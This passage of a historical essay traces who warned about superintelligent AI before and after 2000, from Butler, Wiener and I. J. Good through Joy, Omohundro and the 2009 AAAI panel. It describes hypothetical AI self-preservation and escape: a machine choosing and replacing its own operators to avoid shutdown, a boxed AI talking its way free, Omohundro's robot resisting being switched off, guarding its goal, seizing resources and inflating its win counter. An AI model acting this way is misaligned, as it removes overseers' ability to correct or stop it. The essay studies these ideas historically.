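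Samuel's reply works well against Butler, whose machines have an inner life and a future of their own, but much less well against Wiener. In Wiener's examples, the talisman in "The Monkey's Paw" grants exactly the wish its owner makes, and the bottle factory does exactly what its owner programmed it to do. Bostrom later located much of the danger in what Samuel called "subsidiary" intentions, since staying in operation helps achieve almost any goal. Samuel found it reassuring that such intentions derive from the programmer's, but they could follow logically from the programmer's intentions and still surprise the programmer.

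His view was common. Good (1962) recalled that, around the time Turing was first writing about machine intelligence, most scientists denied that it was feasible. He also recalled that people at computing symposia kept repeating that a computer does only what its programmers tell it to do, except when it goes wrong. Good acknowledged that this cliché had been useful for explaining the computers of the day.

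Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the technology "neither a myth nor a threat to man". His view had not softened seventeen years after Wiener's death, when he drafted comments for the mathematician P. R. Masani on one of Wiener's early papers. In these drafts, Samuel (1981) wrote that Wiener had developed an "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation", and that it was an irony of fate that Wiener had not lived to see his fears prove largely unjustified.

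The same drafts show that Wiener had changed his mind. In 1952 he saw no great harm in computers because he thought they would always be far simpler than the brain. Samuel noted that computers had since outgrown those limits, and he expected them to enter many of the fields Wiener had thought closed to them. Yet Samuel kept Wiener's earlier conclusion that the only danger lay in human stupidity, even though he no longer accepted much of the reasoning behind it.

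So Wiener did receive the treatment that the lone-warner story describes, a generation before Yudkowsky, but he also had an audience. A few years after his 1948 book *Cybernetics*, Time's *Come the Revolution* called him "a prophet who is listened to" by hard-headed businessmen, though they were interested in automated industry and not in a takeover. By the 1960s the fear of a takeover was common too. The historian Hong (2004), in *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, places Wiener's article in a decade of public argument about automation, after the number of general-purpose digital computers in American manufacturing had risen from seven in 1951 to about 7,500 in 1961. The poet Felicia Lamport joked in 1961 that scientists feared their machines would "make mincemeat of Wieners". In the business magazine Fortune, *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964) opened with the ancient worry that man-made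 devices might overwhelm and destroy their makers.

In Hong's account, however, the critics worried mostly about unemployment, about workers becoming part of the machinery, and about a society that valued efficiency over people. The American writer Lewis Mumford's "megamachine", for example, was as much a bureaucracy as a technology. Few of these critics would have had much to say about a computer more intelligent than they were.

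### I. J. Good

I. J. Good, the mathematician who coined the term "intelligence explosion", meets the standard most clearly. He had worked with Turing at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime code-breaking centre, where they talked about intelligent machines and played chess.

Good reached the main idea earlier than people usually say. lukeprog quotes a 1959 text in which Good already predicted the "explosion". Good thought the result could be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing would be to give them the aim of serving human beings. The idea had a precedent in 1949 lectures by the mathematician John von Neumann, who described a critical level of complexity above which machines could build machines more capable than themselves.

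The paper Good is remembered for is more hopeful. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), which many writers date to 1965, begins, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." The documentary filmmaker Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that later writers almost always leave this sentence out. They also tend to drop the end of Good's best-known passage. He called the first such machine the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", which people would apparently not know how to do by themselves.

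In 1970, Good addressed the suggestion that operators should simply be ready to cut the power. In the passage that lukeprog reproduces, he replied that the machine could recommend its own operators, suggest paying them well, and pick older men who would not worry about losing their jobs. Later it could replace them with robots. He concluded that people would have to watch the machine's motivation, as they should with politicians. He hoped that experts would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980, and he wanted someone to start an association to do this.

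I. J. Good's 1965 paper "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" opened with the claim that the "survival of man" depended on the early construction of such a machine. In 1998, in a short third-person biography for an IEEE Computer Society award, he wrote that he now suspected "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He compared people to lemmings and thought they could not stop the machines from taking over because of international competition.

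Barrat obtained the note from Leslie Pendleton, Good's longtime assistant, after Good died. Nobody had read it aloud at the ceremony, and probably only Pendleton knew it existed. New Statesman (2023) quoted the same words much later, but this adds little confirmation because both accounts concern the same document. There is no particular reason to doubt the note. Good's change of mind was smaller than it seems, because he had already named extermination as a possible outcome in 1959 and had since lost only his confidence that anyone could prevent it.

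lukeprog quotes a writer named Cade, who argued in 1966 that the leaders of any country with a superhuman machine would have to either cripple it by restricting its information or hand over the government to it. Cade expected somebody to build one anyway for the power it would bring, and thought the process would end in a single worldwide dictatorship.

### The meeting at Villa Serbelloni, 1972

Good and Wiener were not the only members of their profession to consider the dangers of intelligent machines, as the historian Powell (2023) shows from archives in *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents*. Her article, in the British Society for the History of Science's journal, describes a conference in June 1972 at Villa Serbelloni, on Lake Como in Italy, where ten men discussed threats to humanity that might arise from machines with intelligence comparable to that of humans.

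Donald Michie, who directed machine-intelligence research at Edinburgh and had been a close friend of Good's at Bletchley Park, organised the meeting with money from the Rockefeller Foundation. The speakers included John McCarthy, whose Dartmouth workshop in 1956 had given artificial intelligence its name. Others came from Stanford, IBM, Xerox and Mitsubishi. Lord Balfour of Burleigh, a Bank of Scotland director, attended as the lay assessor. Michie included Good's paper on ultraintelligent machines in the reading.

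He handed out the same questionnaire on the first and last days. It asked how many years, from five to fifty, it would take to build machines about as intelligent as an adult human. It also asked whether human intellectual life would wither or flourish as a result, and whether there was a significant risk of "an ultimate 'take-over'". The group drew up a list of dangers, among them:

- people losing control because they could not understand complex systems;
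- people losing freedom as they handed decisions to machines;
- "aids for political megalomaniacs", and better tools for surveillance, persuasion and coercion;
- cut-throat international competition in machine intelligence.

After making this list, the group mostly decided to wait. McCarthy thought it "too early to speculate", and Balfour was unsure that the time was right. The group considered some countermeasures, such as state monitoring of access to large databases, but its main answer to the loss of control was more research on programs that could understand other programs. In a statement they all signed, they acknowledged important social consequences but did not call for action, because machine intelligence needed more time to develop.

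Powell calls it disingenuous to claim that it was too early. The participants had just spent the meeting speculating in some detail, and McCarthy's own patience depended on the speculation that AI would eventually help people choose better policies. She also suspects that money played a part. The mathematician James Lighthill was completing a report that would move British funding away from work like Michie's. As the report neared completion, Michie's planned discussion of threats became one of threats and benefits, and the word "responsibility" disappeared from the conference title.

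The timing suggests that the Lighthill report influenced Michie, but Powell says only that it might have. A researcher could also have believed in good faith that the danger was real and that any precaution would be premature. Nobody in 1972 knew how to build such a machine, so it was hard to know what a safeguard would look like. If McCarthy made a mistake, it was to treat this as a reason to stop discussing the matter.

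Michie asked for £4,000 for a two-year study, and tried to bring the group together again in Greece in 1974, 1975 and 1976. Each attempt failed, partly because few of his colleagues were interested, and he turned increasingly to historians and politicians.

Several pioneers of AI considered its risks, wrote them down and postponed the problem. This complicates the remark in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* that the pioneers for the most part did not consider that their enterprise might be risky. An earlier historian, Margaret Boden, also missed this, writing that McCarthy had refused to attend when he was in fact one of the speakers.

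### Weizenbaum and the later figures

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computing professor at MIT, came closest to being a lone warner in this period. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he condemned his colleagues, whom he called the "artificial intelligentsia", for failing to ask what they were doing to humanity. They attacked the book in reviews, and Michie accused him of demagogy. Powell reports that historians have portrayed Weizenbaum as a solitary heretic, although she thinks this exaggerates his distance from people like Michie, who also worried about incomprehensible programs.

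Weizenbaum in 1976 fits the role of the lone warner much better than his warning fits the AI safety story. He feared what computers would do to people's image of themselves, and wanted human answers to human questions. Even a mediocre program would pose this danger if people trusted it with decisions they ought to make themselves. Someone who shares only this worry has no reason to fear extinction, and would presumably find a perfectly obedient superintelligence nearly as troubling as a disobedient one.

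In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec accepted that intelligent machines "threaten our existence" but thought people should rush to build them anyway, because a culture that stops growing will eventually face a disaster it cannot survive, such as a virus or an asteroid. As the book's title implies, he saw the machines as humanity's descendants. He therefore considered the future he described a form of survival, though many people would call it an existential catastrophe.

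In his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science fiction novelist Vernor Vinge argued that locking up a superintelligence and only talking to it would be useless as a safeguard. In a passage that lukeprog quotes, he asked readers to imagine being confined to their own house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. He thought that over a period of years, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set him free.

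By 1997 the idea was appearing in popular books. Kevin Warwick, a British professor of cybernetics, published *March of the Machines* that year. Its subtitle, *Why the New Race of Robots Will Rule the World*, asserts the first two parts of the standard.

The table scores the people whose arguments are clear enough to judge.

| Who | Machines surpass humans | Humans lose control | Something should be done |
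|---|---|---|---|
| Butler, 1863 | Yes | Yes, though the machines are kind | Yes, perhaps in jest: destroy them all |
| Turing, 1951 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Wiener, 1960 | Partly: in speed and at some tasks | Yes | Yes: understanding must keep pace |
| Good, 1959–1970 | Yes | Yes, unless their aims are right | Yes: set their aims, found an association |
| Serbelloni group, 1972 | Partly: human-level machines | Yes, as one risk of several | Mostly later |
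| Weizenbaum, 1976 | No | Partly: people hand over their judgement | Yes: restraint by researchers |
| Moravec, 1988 | Yes | Yes | No: hurry |
| Vinge, 1993 | Yes | Yes | Partly: he doubted that confinement would work |

Only I. J. Good clearly meets every criterion. Samuel Butler also does if he was serious, and Norbert Wiener does if being too fast for people counts as surpassing them. That is a short list for 130 years, but most of the others miss only one criterion, usually the one about what to do.

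### Films and novels

One reader of Matthews's essay objected that *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), *The Terminator* (1984) and *The Matrix* (1999) had already spread the idea of dangerous superintelligent machines, so the AI safety community could not take credit for it. The objection is fair as a point about public awareness, since these films had made the idea familiar by 2000.

A film gives its audience no reason to think that a real machine would behave like the one on the screen. A screenwriter needs a conflict, and can get one by making the machine hostile. The audience doesn't learn how engineers who wanted a helpful machine ended up with a hostile one, how likely this is, or what anyone should do about it. The danger that Wiener and Good described can arise without a hostile machine.

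Some written science fiction went further and described failures that AI safety researchers later analysed in papers. In Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands* (1947), robots told to serve and obey people and guard them from harm end up interfering with every part of human life and lobotomising those who resist. In Thomas Ryan's *The Adolescence of P1* (1977), a program that spreads between computers learns to improve itself, gathers resources and fakes its own death to grow in secret. The colonists in Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) carefully watch the superintelligence they are building for signs of deception, but it leaks into the laboratory's network and makes the most cautious staff look incompetent.

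A novel can show that a failure is conceivable and help people notice it, but it isn't evidence that the failure is likely, because the novelist decides how the story ends. I. J. Good seems to have found the association with science fiction a burden. He admitted in his ultraintelligence paper that his remarks might appear fanciful, but insisted that they deserved emphasis "outside of science fiction".

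### Ideas without an organisation

Defenders of the lone-warner story can fairly reply that most of these predecessors wrote a few pages and went back to their main work. None of them created an organisation to study how people could control superhuman machines, or trained researchers to do so.

The reply is a little unfair to Wiener. The philosopher Bynum writes in *Norbert Wiener's Vision* that Wiener began to write and lecture on the social and ethical problems of computing soon after the Second World War. Wiener returned to them in *God and Golem, Inc.*, published the year he died. Good returned to the subject in every decade from the 1950s to the 1990s. But Wiener left no school of people working on how to put the right purpose into a machine, and Michie could not even arrange a second meeting. The association that Good wanted by 1980 had no real counterpart until Yudkowsky and the Atkinses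 founded their institute in 2000, and they first meant to speed up the technology.

The absence of a research programme before 2000 may reflect the state of the technology more than a lack of foresight. In 1960 the best example of a machine that could outdo its maker was a checkers program. But Yudkowsky had no superintelligence to study in 2000 either, and he and his colleagues built an organisation that lasted. They deserve credit for that persistence, but not for being the first or only people to see the problem.

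The last entry in lukeprog's timeline is the Extropians, a futurist group whose mailing list started in 1991. In hundreds of discussions, its members proposed ideas that Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Goertzel and others later developed in public. The group gave the young Yudkowsky an audience that took the subject seriously before his institute existed.

The early warners acknowledged their predecessors, even if people who tell the lone-warner story leave them out. The Singularity Institute took its name from the idea that Vinge had popularised, and Bostrom quotes Good's famous passage in the first chapter of *Superintelligence*. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), both members of the institute, listed Turing, Good, von Neumann and Vinge among those who had discussed the question before them.

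Wei Dai, a LessWrong member, told Muehlhauser that the timeline was probably not worth the time it took, because knowing who first had an idea does not help anyone decide what to do now. Muehlhauser answered that it could "reduce unwarranted hero worship" and help people estimate how often others reach the same conclusions independently. He admitted that he had found no good ideas in the old literature that were new to him.

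His point about independence counts against reading too much into the list of predecessors, because several of the eight people in the table learned of the danger from one another rather than noticing it separately. Turing and Wiener had both read Butler. Good had worked with Turing, and Michie was Good's friend and gave his paper to the group at Villa Serbelloni.

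## Others who warned between 2000 and 2015

The claim that Yudkowsky and Bostrom were alone in these years could mean that nobody else thought advanced AI might destroy humanity, that nobody else worked on the problem full time, or that nobody with standing in science or technology endorsed the worry. Other people shared their view throughout, but very few others worked on the problem full time until about 2011, and hardly any leading AI researcher backed them publicly before 2014.

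### Bill Joy in *Wired*

In April 2000 the technology magazine *Wired* published *Why the future doesn't need us*, a long essay by Bill Joy on the possibility that intelligent robots would replace humanity. Joy was co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy (2000) traced his alarm to a conversation in a hotel bar in the autumn of 1998, when the inventor Ray Kurzweil told him that people were going to become robots or merge with them. Kurzweil looked forward to this, but Joy, who had spent his career struggling to make software reliable, doubted that it would go as well as Kurzweil hoped.

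Joy expected computers to be about a million times as powerful by 2030, which he thought would be enough for human-level intelligence. An intelligent robot could then copy itself. He grouped robots with genetic engineering and nanotechnology (building machines from individual molecules) because all three can produce things that multiply, whereas a bomb goes off only once.

He took one extinction scenario from Moravec, who thought robot industries would compete for matter, energy and space until biological humans could no longer afford to live. He took another from a passage in Kurzweil's book, and learned on turning the page that Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, had written it. In that passage, people hand more and more decisions to machines because the machines decide better, until switching the machines off would amount to suicide.

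None of this depends on a badly specified goal, which is central to Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's argument. Joy proposed a drastic remedy he called "relinquishment", in which people would give up the most dangerous technologies and stop pursuing some kinds of knowledge. His model was the American decision to abandon biological weapons, which a treaty made international in 1972. He admitted that compliance would be harder to check when companies were developing the technology for profit.

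Yudkowsky's institute opened three months later. He would become the main character of the lone-warner story, but in 2000 he was still trying to speed up AI development when a famous engineer was already asking the world to hold back.

Joy did feel isolated, and complained that people who knew about the dangers seemed "strangely silent". By his account, they told him that his worries were old hat and that experts had written about all this before, but they didn't laugh at him. Brown and Duguid, two writers on technology who replied to the essay, called him an "awe-inspiring technologist". They compared the debate to the 1950s, when enthusiasts expected a nuclear generator in every home, pessimists expected apocalypse, and each side was waiting to say "I told you so".

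Joy raised the subject at two Aspen Institute events and proposed that the American Academy of Arts and Sciences take it up. He then continued working on software.

### Who else held the view

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) named machine intelligence among the technologies that could determine whether humanity has a future. He also wrote that some of the gravest threats "have gone almost unrecognized", which comes close to claiming to be alone. But the paper began as a talk to people who were already interested. He gave it at a Foresight Institute gathering, according to the institute's *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*. Eric Drexler, who popularised nanotechnology, had started the institute in the late 1980s to prepare society for such technologies.

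Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, published *Super-Intelligent Machines* in the same year. He wanted designers to give these machines the goal of making people happy, and the machines would learn to recognise happiness from faces and voices. Yudkowsky objected that a machine might satisfy this goal by filling the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiling faces. They disagreed about the remedy, but both thought the designers' choice of goal mattered a great deal.

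The American judge and legal scholar Richard Posner discussed the risk at some length in *Catastrophe* (2004). According to Timelines Wiki, which quotes a later MIRI blog post, he worried about machines that become self-aware and refuse to take orders from "a dumber species". This scenario is closer to a machine rebellion in a film than to Bostrom's paperclip machine.

In *The Artilect War* (2005), Hugo de Garis, an Australian researcher who was trying to build artificial brains, predicted a war between people over whether to build "artilects", his word for godlike artificial intellects. He expected humanity to divide into Cosmists, who would want to build them, and Terrans, who would fight to stop them. He thought the war would kill billions, possibly before any machine had harmed people. De Garis leaned towards the Cosmists himself.

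Shane Legg's doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), is mostly about how to define intelligence mathematically. He scored an agent by how well it achieves its goals across all computable environments, giving more weight to simpler ones. On this definition a machine with a very high score could achieve almost anything, so Legg ended the thesis by urging people to prepare for such a machine. In 2010 he co-founded DeepMind, a company that aimed to build one.

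How many people shared the view depends on how precisely one states it. By 2005, several quite different writers had published the claim that AI could end humanity or come close, but far fewer had published the narrower claim that a superintelligence would probably kill everyone because its makers chose its goal carelessly.

### Omohundro's chess robot

The American computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the clearest argument of the period for why a harmless goal can make a machine dangerous. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, which appeared in a conference volume the following year, used "drives" for tendencies that an advanced AI will have unless its designers explicitly counteract them. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a ten-minute presentation he gave in Memphis in March 2008, explained them with a robot that plays chess:

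1. The robot has a goal, to play good chess, and takes whatever actions are most likely to achieve it. It doesn't matter whether engineers built it from neural networks or from logical rules.
2. Better software would improve every game it ever plays, so it has a strong reason to improve itself. If engineers block access to its code, the block becomes another problem to solve.
3. A careless change to the software could alter the goal. The robot therefore has a reason to represent its goal precisely and protect it, because a robot that no longer values chess will play less of it.
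4. A robot that someone has switched off plays no chess, so it has a reason to prevent this.
5. More computing power, energy and matter would help it play better, and nothing in its goal gives it a reason to care whom it hurts in getting them.

Omohundro's third step relied on a theorem from economics. An agent with consistent preferences behaves as though it gave every outcome a number, called its utility, and chose the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the possible outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. An agent with inconsistent preferences wastes resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles forever, and a rival could charge them for each trip. Markets and natural selection remove only the weaknesses that a competitor is already exploiting, but a machine that can inspect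 its own code could look for all its weaknesses in advance.

He allowed a few exceptions. A machine might change its own goal to include revenge, for example, if showing this to an enemy would deter an attack. He also thought much depended on how designers worded the goal. If they told the robot to maximise the number in its record of games won, it could increase the number without playing.

The fourth and fifth steps matter most for human safety. They need hardly any of the economics, but they do need a machine that can represent its own off switch and do something about it. *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), a blog post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems research project at Utrecht University, objects that a chess program can't act outside its search space, the set of positions and moves it examines. That is true of ordinary chess programs, and Omohundro invited the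 objection by choosing chess as his example. But his argument was about "sufficiently powerful" systems that plan actions in the world, so the objection limits where his argument applies without refuting it.

Mark Waser raised a deeper objection in 2008. He argued that intelligent behaviour tends towards ethics, so very capable systems are less likely to be a threat. If he was right, the drives might exist but be outweighed by ethical motives. The argument for the drives also shows only that a machine would have a reason to resist people, not that it could succeed.

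Omohundro had expected listeners to accept the point and start designing safe systems. But in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) recalled that people had stood up at his lectures, red in the face, and screamed that economics doesn't describe intelligence. He added that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with the logic. In the same post, he wrote that he had seen no evidence that giving machines safe goals was extremely hard. By then he and Yudkowsky agreed much more about why a machine might be dangerous than about how likely people were to prevent the danger.

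### Who worked on it full time

Most of these people had other work. Posner was a federal appeals judge, and Legg and de Garis were trying to build the kind of machine they had warned about.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, came closer to making the danger his main subject. He thought engineers should learn to confine an AI and prove that it was safe, instead of trying to teach it morality. He developed this view in *Artificial Superintelligence* (2015). James Barrat, the filmmaker who found I. J. Good's late note, brought the subject to general readers in *Our Final Invention* (2013), a year before Bostrom's better-known book.

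Timelines Wiki lists only two organisations studying such dangers before 2011, Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's, and Bostrom's also worked on many other subjects. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute followed in 2011, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge in 2013 and the Future of Life Institute in 2014. For about a decade, there were almost no jobs for people who wanted to work on how to control a superintelligence. In this sense the early writers were nearly alone, and they deserve credit for staying with the subject.

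### Who with standing endorsed it

In 2008, Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, set up a panel to examine the long-term future of AI. He chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI described the panel's job as discussing "the myths and potential realities of anxieties about long-term futures" and whether researchers needed guidelines or policies to constrain what autonomous systems do.

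The 25 members included the AI historian Margaret Boden and some of the best-known people in AI, among them Andrew Ng, Tom Mitchell, Barbara Grosz and Sebastian Thrun. None were from Yudkowsky's or Bostrom's institute. After several months of discussion by email and phone, 19 members met at Asilomar in California on 21 and 22 February 2009, according to AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures*. The chairs liked the site's association with a 1975 meeting where molecular biologists had considered the risks of altering genes.

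One of the panel's three groups focused on whether people might lose control of AI. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported that members were sceptical overall, so the panel is evidence that leaders of the field were considering the subject, but not that they endorsed the warnings. Still, some members wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion" better, and the panel as a whole supported more work on checking how complex systems might behave. Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, described the panel as the origin of a Stanford University study that is meant to continue for a century.

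Stuart Russell, a professor at Berkeley, is the most important case. He and Peter Norvig, a research director at Google, wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard university textbook. According to Timelines Wiki, the third edition, from December 2009, was the first edition to mention Friendly AI and cite Yudkowsky. The book also includes a suggestion by Marvin Minsky, one of AI's founders, that a machine told to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics, might use up the Earth to build supercomputers. A student who took an ordinary AI course in 2010 could have come across the central idea in the assigned reading.

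In 2014 Russell went beyond citing the idea in a textbook and endorsed it. That spring he signed a newspaper article with Stephen Hawking and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek that warned against dismissing superintelligent machines as science fiction. In November he wrote, in a discussion on the website Edge called "The Myth of AI", that the worry had nothing to do with machines becoming conscious. He argued that a machine optimising a quantity that depends on only some of the variables in a situation will often push the others to extreme values, and people may care about one of those. He later repeated Omohundro's argument in Scientific American, using the example of a robot that has a reason to disable its off switch because it can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off.

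By then other researchers were changing their minds. In his slides *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that in 2009 the warnings had come from outside AI and seemed too alarmist to the panel. He reported that five years later a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently, mainly because machines were finally starting to perceive the world. Meanwhile Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* called "a curious nonfiction book", had reached the New York Times best-seller list.

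In January 2015, almost eight years before ChatGPT, the Future of Life Institute brought academics and others together in Puerto Rico, and Russell, Norvig and Hawking signed its open letter on making AI "robust and beneficial". Soares later called the conference the turning point when top academics began to focus on the risk. The claim that the early writers lacked support from leading AI researchers is therefore mostly right for 2005 but wrong for 2015.

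### Separate discoveries or one network

If ten people reach the same conclusion separately, that is better evidence for it than if one persuades the other nine. In *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961), the American sociologist Robert Merton argued that it is normal in science for several people to make the same discovery independently, as Newton and Leibniz did with calculus. He and Elinor Barber examined 264 such cases, most of which involved two people. Merton thought many more never come to light, because researchers drop their work when they see someone else has published the result.

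Few of the warnings after 2000 would count as separate discoveries. The connections run through mailing lists, conferences and donors:

- Yudkowsky arranged a game in 2002, and again in 2005, in which he played an AI and tried to talk another person into releasing it. His opponents came from the small online circle around his mailing list, SL4. The 2005 opponent was Carl Shulman, whom Omohundro credited in Memphis with the exception about revenge.
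- When Yudkowsky, in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, presented his first long treatment of the subject in 2001, it came with praise from Drexler and Ben Goertzel. Goertzel had employed Legg and later co-edited the volume that contained Omohundro's paper.
- Legg won a prize of 10,000 Canadian dollars from the Singularity Institute. He and Demis Hassabis, another founder of DeepMind, spoke in 2010 at the Singularity Summit, the institute's yearly conference, and met Thiel.
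- Bostrom spoke at the first summit in 2006, and Omohundro and Norvig at the second.
- Yampolskiy was a visiting fellow at the Singularity Institute, and Barrat interviewed Yudkowsky and Omohundro for his book.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gave money to Yudkowsky's institute, co-founded the Cambridge centre and invested in DeepMind. Timelines Wiki reports that people believe he, Thiel, Legg and Hassabis influenced Google's decision to set up an AI ethics board when it bought DeepMind in 2014.

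A few people fit Merton's pattern of independent discovery better. According to MIRI's blog, Posner was intellectually independent of Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Joy didn't draw on them either, though he borrowed heavily from Moravec and Kurzweil. Minsky's machine is so similar to Bostrom's paperclip factory that the two could be independent discoveries of the same idea, but it is unclear when Minsky first suggested his. Russell knew Yudkowsky's work by 2009 and also quoted Wiener, so he had at least two sources.

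That leaves perhaps three or four partly separate lines of thought rather than ten, which is weak support for saying that many experts independently confirmed the danger. The warners also shared mailing lists, conferences and funders, which weakens the claim that they were alone. Merton's point about abandoned work applies here too. After 2003, anyone who became interested in the subject could find Bostrom's papers within minutes, so the shortage of later independent discoveries doesn't show that the idea was hard to come up with.

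### Warnings about other harms

The American roboticist Ron Arkin also spoke at the Memphis conference, on the ethics of military robots. According to Omohundro, Arkin said that some of the audience might wish he were discussing chess machines instead.

Many people in these years warned about automated systems that already existed or soon would. The British roboticist Noel Sharkey campaigned against weapons that choose their own targets. In 2008 the legal scholar Danielle Citron described how programmers had written hundreds of incorrect rules into Colorado's benefits system, which then refused help to people entitled to it. Latanya Sweeney, a computer scientist at Harvard, found in 2013 that a Google search for a name common among black Americans was more likely to bring up an advertisement suggesting the person had been arrested.

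Two of the AAAI panel's three groups worked on problems of this sort. They discussed who would be liable when an autonomous system made a costly mistake, and how living with machines that imitate affection would affect people. They also worried that criminals or hostile governments might use AI to make malware that studies its victims over a long period and then acts in secret. Horvitz and Selman knew of no such attacks, and recommended research on defences before any occurred.

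Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen's book *Moral Machines* (2008) was about how to build machines that can make moral decisions. They worried more about the limited systems of the near future than about superintelligence, but they followed the debate about superintelligence too. In July 2009, they shared the list of panel members with their blog's readers in *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*.

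People who tell the lone-warner story rarely mention any of them. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the 2003 paper that introduced the paperclip machine, Bostrom called the ethics of superintelligence "quite distinct" from the problems of existing automation and information systems. On that basis, it is fair to leave Sweeney out of a list of people who feared extinction. She was studying discrimination, and she could have been right about it whether or not superintelligence was possible.

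The lone-warner story stops being fair when its tellers call the warners vindicated because AI has turned out to be hard to control or harmful to the public. Citron and Sharkey had been saying that about automated systems since before 2010, and Citron could point to people who had already lost their benefits. A story limited to extinction can fairly name only a few warners, but many people besides Yudkowsky and Bostrom predicted that automated systems would do serious harm their makers didn't intend.

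## How mainstream AI researchers received the warnings

Some AI researchers mocked the people who warned about superintelligence, some ignored the subject, some gave reasons for disagreeing, and a fair number agreed. People who tell the lone-warner story tend to remember everyone who didn't agree as a mocker, but the researchers who gave reasons took the warnings seriously enough to answer them.

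### Ridicule

The best-known jibe came from Andrew Ng, who had taught AI at Stanford, built it at Google and then moved to the Chinese search company Baidu. In February 2015 a journalist asked him about the fear that AI might wipe out humanity. Splinter's *The case against killer robots* quotes Ng as saying that he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil, just as he didn't work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". He said that in a few hundred years people might be dying of pollution in crowded Martian colonies, and someone might ask how he could fail to care, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now".

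Ng was making an argument as well as a joke. He granted that the problem might be serious one day, perhaps in hundreds or thousands of years, but said he didn't know how anyone could usefully work on it yet. He argued that human-level AI needed very different methods, since translation programs trained on far more text than a person could read in a lifetime still translated much worse than people. He was more worried about machines taking jobs.

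Ng was also answering a weaker claim than Bostrom's. He talked about software turning evil and becoming conscious, but Bostrom's paperclip machine does neither. Much of the scorn in the article comes from the journalist, who wrote that when Ng hears Musk or Hawking on the subject "you can practically hear him facepalming".

Siegel (2015) shared Ng's interview with readers of the robotics site Robohub in *The case against killer robots*. A LessWrong user posted the Mars passage, including Ng's reasons, as *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* ("UFAI" is unfriendly AI). A year later, Ng gave a conference audience a shorter version without the reasons. Higginbotham (2016) quoted it in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* as "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars."

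In September 2016, Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, wrote an article in *MIT Technology Review* arguing against Bostrom and quoted an anonymous AAAI fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. Stuart Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe objected to personal attacks in their reply, *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Etzioni then apologised publicly and said he had already apologised to Bostrom by email, and that Bostrom had accepted.

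Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and prominent rationalist blogger, recalled most people's response around 2007 as "Haha, come back when anyone believes this besides random Internet crackpots" in Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk*. This is his paraphrase, and it describes people in general rather than AI researchers, but it is still good evidence of what it was like to take the subject seriously at the time.

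### Neglect

Neglect is harder to document, because people leave few records of the subjects they ignored, but budgets give some idea of it. MIRI and Bostrom's institute were each spending about $1 million a year in August 2015, according to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015). Google had paid about $500 million for DeepMind the year before.

AI researchers seldom asked one another when human-level AI might arrive. Luke Muehlhauser, by then at Open Philanthropy, looked for old surveys on the question and found one from 1972, but knew of none between then and 2005 (Muehlhauser 2016).

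According to one researcher who entered machine learning during the boom after 2012, strangers at conferences would ask about the researcher's work, hear that it was meant to stop AI from killing everyone, call that cool, and name their own specialities. When asked whether they worried about it themselves, they would say not really. A few people were openly hostile, but most were so politely incurious that the researcher felt like a cult member they were trying not to provoke.

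### Disagreement

The AAAI panel of 2008–2009 left the best record of what leading researchers thought before deep learning took off. Its chairs, Horvitz and Selman, reported overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems, ideas they associated with futurists, novels and films. The group that had studied these ideas wanted to tell the public that such radical outcomes were unlikely, explain why scientists felt comfortable, and return attention to shorter-term problems.

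The chairs' interim report does not explain why scientists felt comfortable, though it mentions that AI researchers found the pace of progress somewhat disappointing. The confidence is also odd because some panelists wanted more research just to define "intelligence explosion" properly, and it is difficult to know that something is improbable before defining it.

The panel was also divided. Its members included Ng, Etzioni and David McAllester, a respected machine-learning researcher in Chicago. According to Slate Star Codex, McAllester chaired the group on long-term control. He thought machines would inevitably learn to design better versions of themselves, and called this an "incredibly dangerous scenario".

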